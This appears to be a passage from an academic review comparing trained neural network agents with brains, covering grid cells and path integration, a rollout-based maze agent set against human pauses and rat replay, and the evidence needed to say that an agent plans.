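Schaeffer and colleagues give two general reasons for caution. Different training objectives can lead to the same activity, and a single objective can have several solutions, so a trained network may use a different one from the brain.

Path integration is a clear example of the second problem. According to Dorrell and Whittington, standard recurrent networks with grid-like units appear to track position with other units, which fire in parallel bands across the floor. The networks can track position even without their grid units. They split the task in two, with separate groups of band-like units following movement along different directions.

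Recordings from the entorhinal cortex instead support a circuit in which some cells respond to both a lattice of places and a direction of travel. These cells pass activity to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. The network and the animal thus perform the same task with similar-looking cells but apparently by different mechanisms, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

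The five trained maze agents all have the same design, so their agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but not that other designs would lead to it. Jensen and colleagues varied the network's size, the maximum length of a rollout and the time each rollout took, but in every version the agent could take extra time over a decision only by running a rollout. Agents with other ways to use that time might hesitate in the same places.

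Researchers could test this by training several kinds of planner on the same mazes. One could search backwards from the goal, and another could run until its activity settled. If all of them hesitated where people do, the pattern would reflect the task. If only the rollout agent predicted people's hesitations after controlling for distance, the match would be much better evidence for rollouts.

### What the rollout agent contributes

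Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) defend the use of networks in vision research in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*. They point out that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform the tasks and make testable predictions for any input. If networks are a language for stating hypotheses, as they argue, then one network's failure counts against the hypothesis it expresses but not against the approach. This flexibility also makes the approach hard to refute, so the evidence has to concern particular networks.

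The maze agent does well by this standard. It performs the same task as the human participants, and Jensen and colleagues didn't fit its timing to their pauses. It could have learned to run most of its rollouts near the goal, or to stop using them. Either result would have counted against the proposal that people's pauses reflect a good balance between thinking and moving.

The model also led the team to analyse the rat recordings in new ways. They sorted replays by success and by order within a pause, because the agent's behaviour depended on whether a rollout succeeded and its policy improved with successive rollouts. Any account of replay now has to explain the patterns they found in rats, including accounts in which replay has nothing to do with planning.

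### When the word "planning" is earned

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agents saw only a window of 9 by 11 squares around them, and had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. They had no explicit world model and could not choose to run a simulation. In a new landscape they first explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes, preferring patches where they had eaten less.

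The researchers call this behaviour "planning-like", which is appropriately cautious because an agent could go straight back to food by tracking the food's direction in its hidden state, without predicting what will happen on the way. To look for plans, the researchers also trained linear decoders to predict an agent's future positions from its hidden state. Successful decoding would not by itself show planning, because if an agent usually keeps walking in the same direction, its heading alone gives a good idea of where it will be in ten steps.

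Under a stricter standard, a system plans only if it represents what would follow from an action it hasn't taken, and this representation changes what it does in a way that depends on the predicted outcome. Recordings can provide evidence of the representation, but testing whether it changes behavior in this way requires an intervention.

The rollout agent meets both, as the paired test of successful and failed rollouts showed. The Sokoban agent also changed its route when researchers altered the plan in its hidden state. Both agents can therefore reasonably be said to plan, and the rollout agent to do so with rollouts.

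These tests settle the question only for the agents. In rats, replays that go around newly placed barriers are good evidence for the first requirement. For the second, researchers have disrupted or prolonged ripples but haven't shown that the effect of a replay depends on where it leads.

Guest and Martin also distinguish what a system does from how it does it, and "planning" can refer to either. An animal could plan without replay, so showing that a rat plans would not show that replay is the mechanism.
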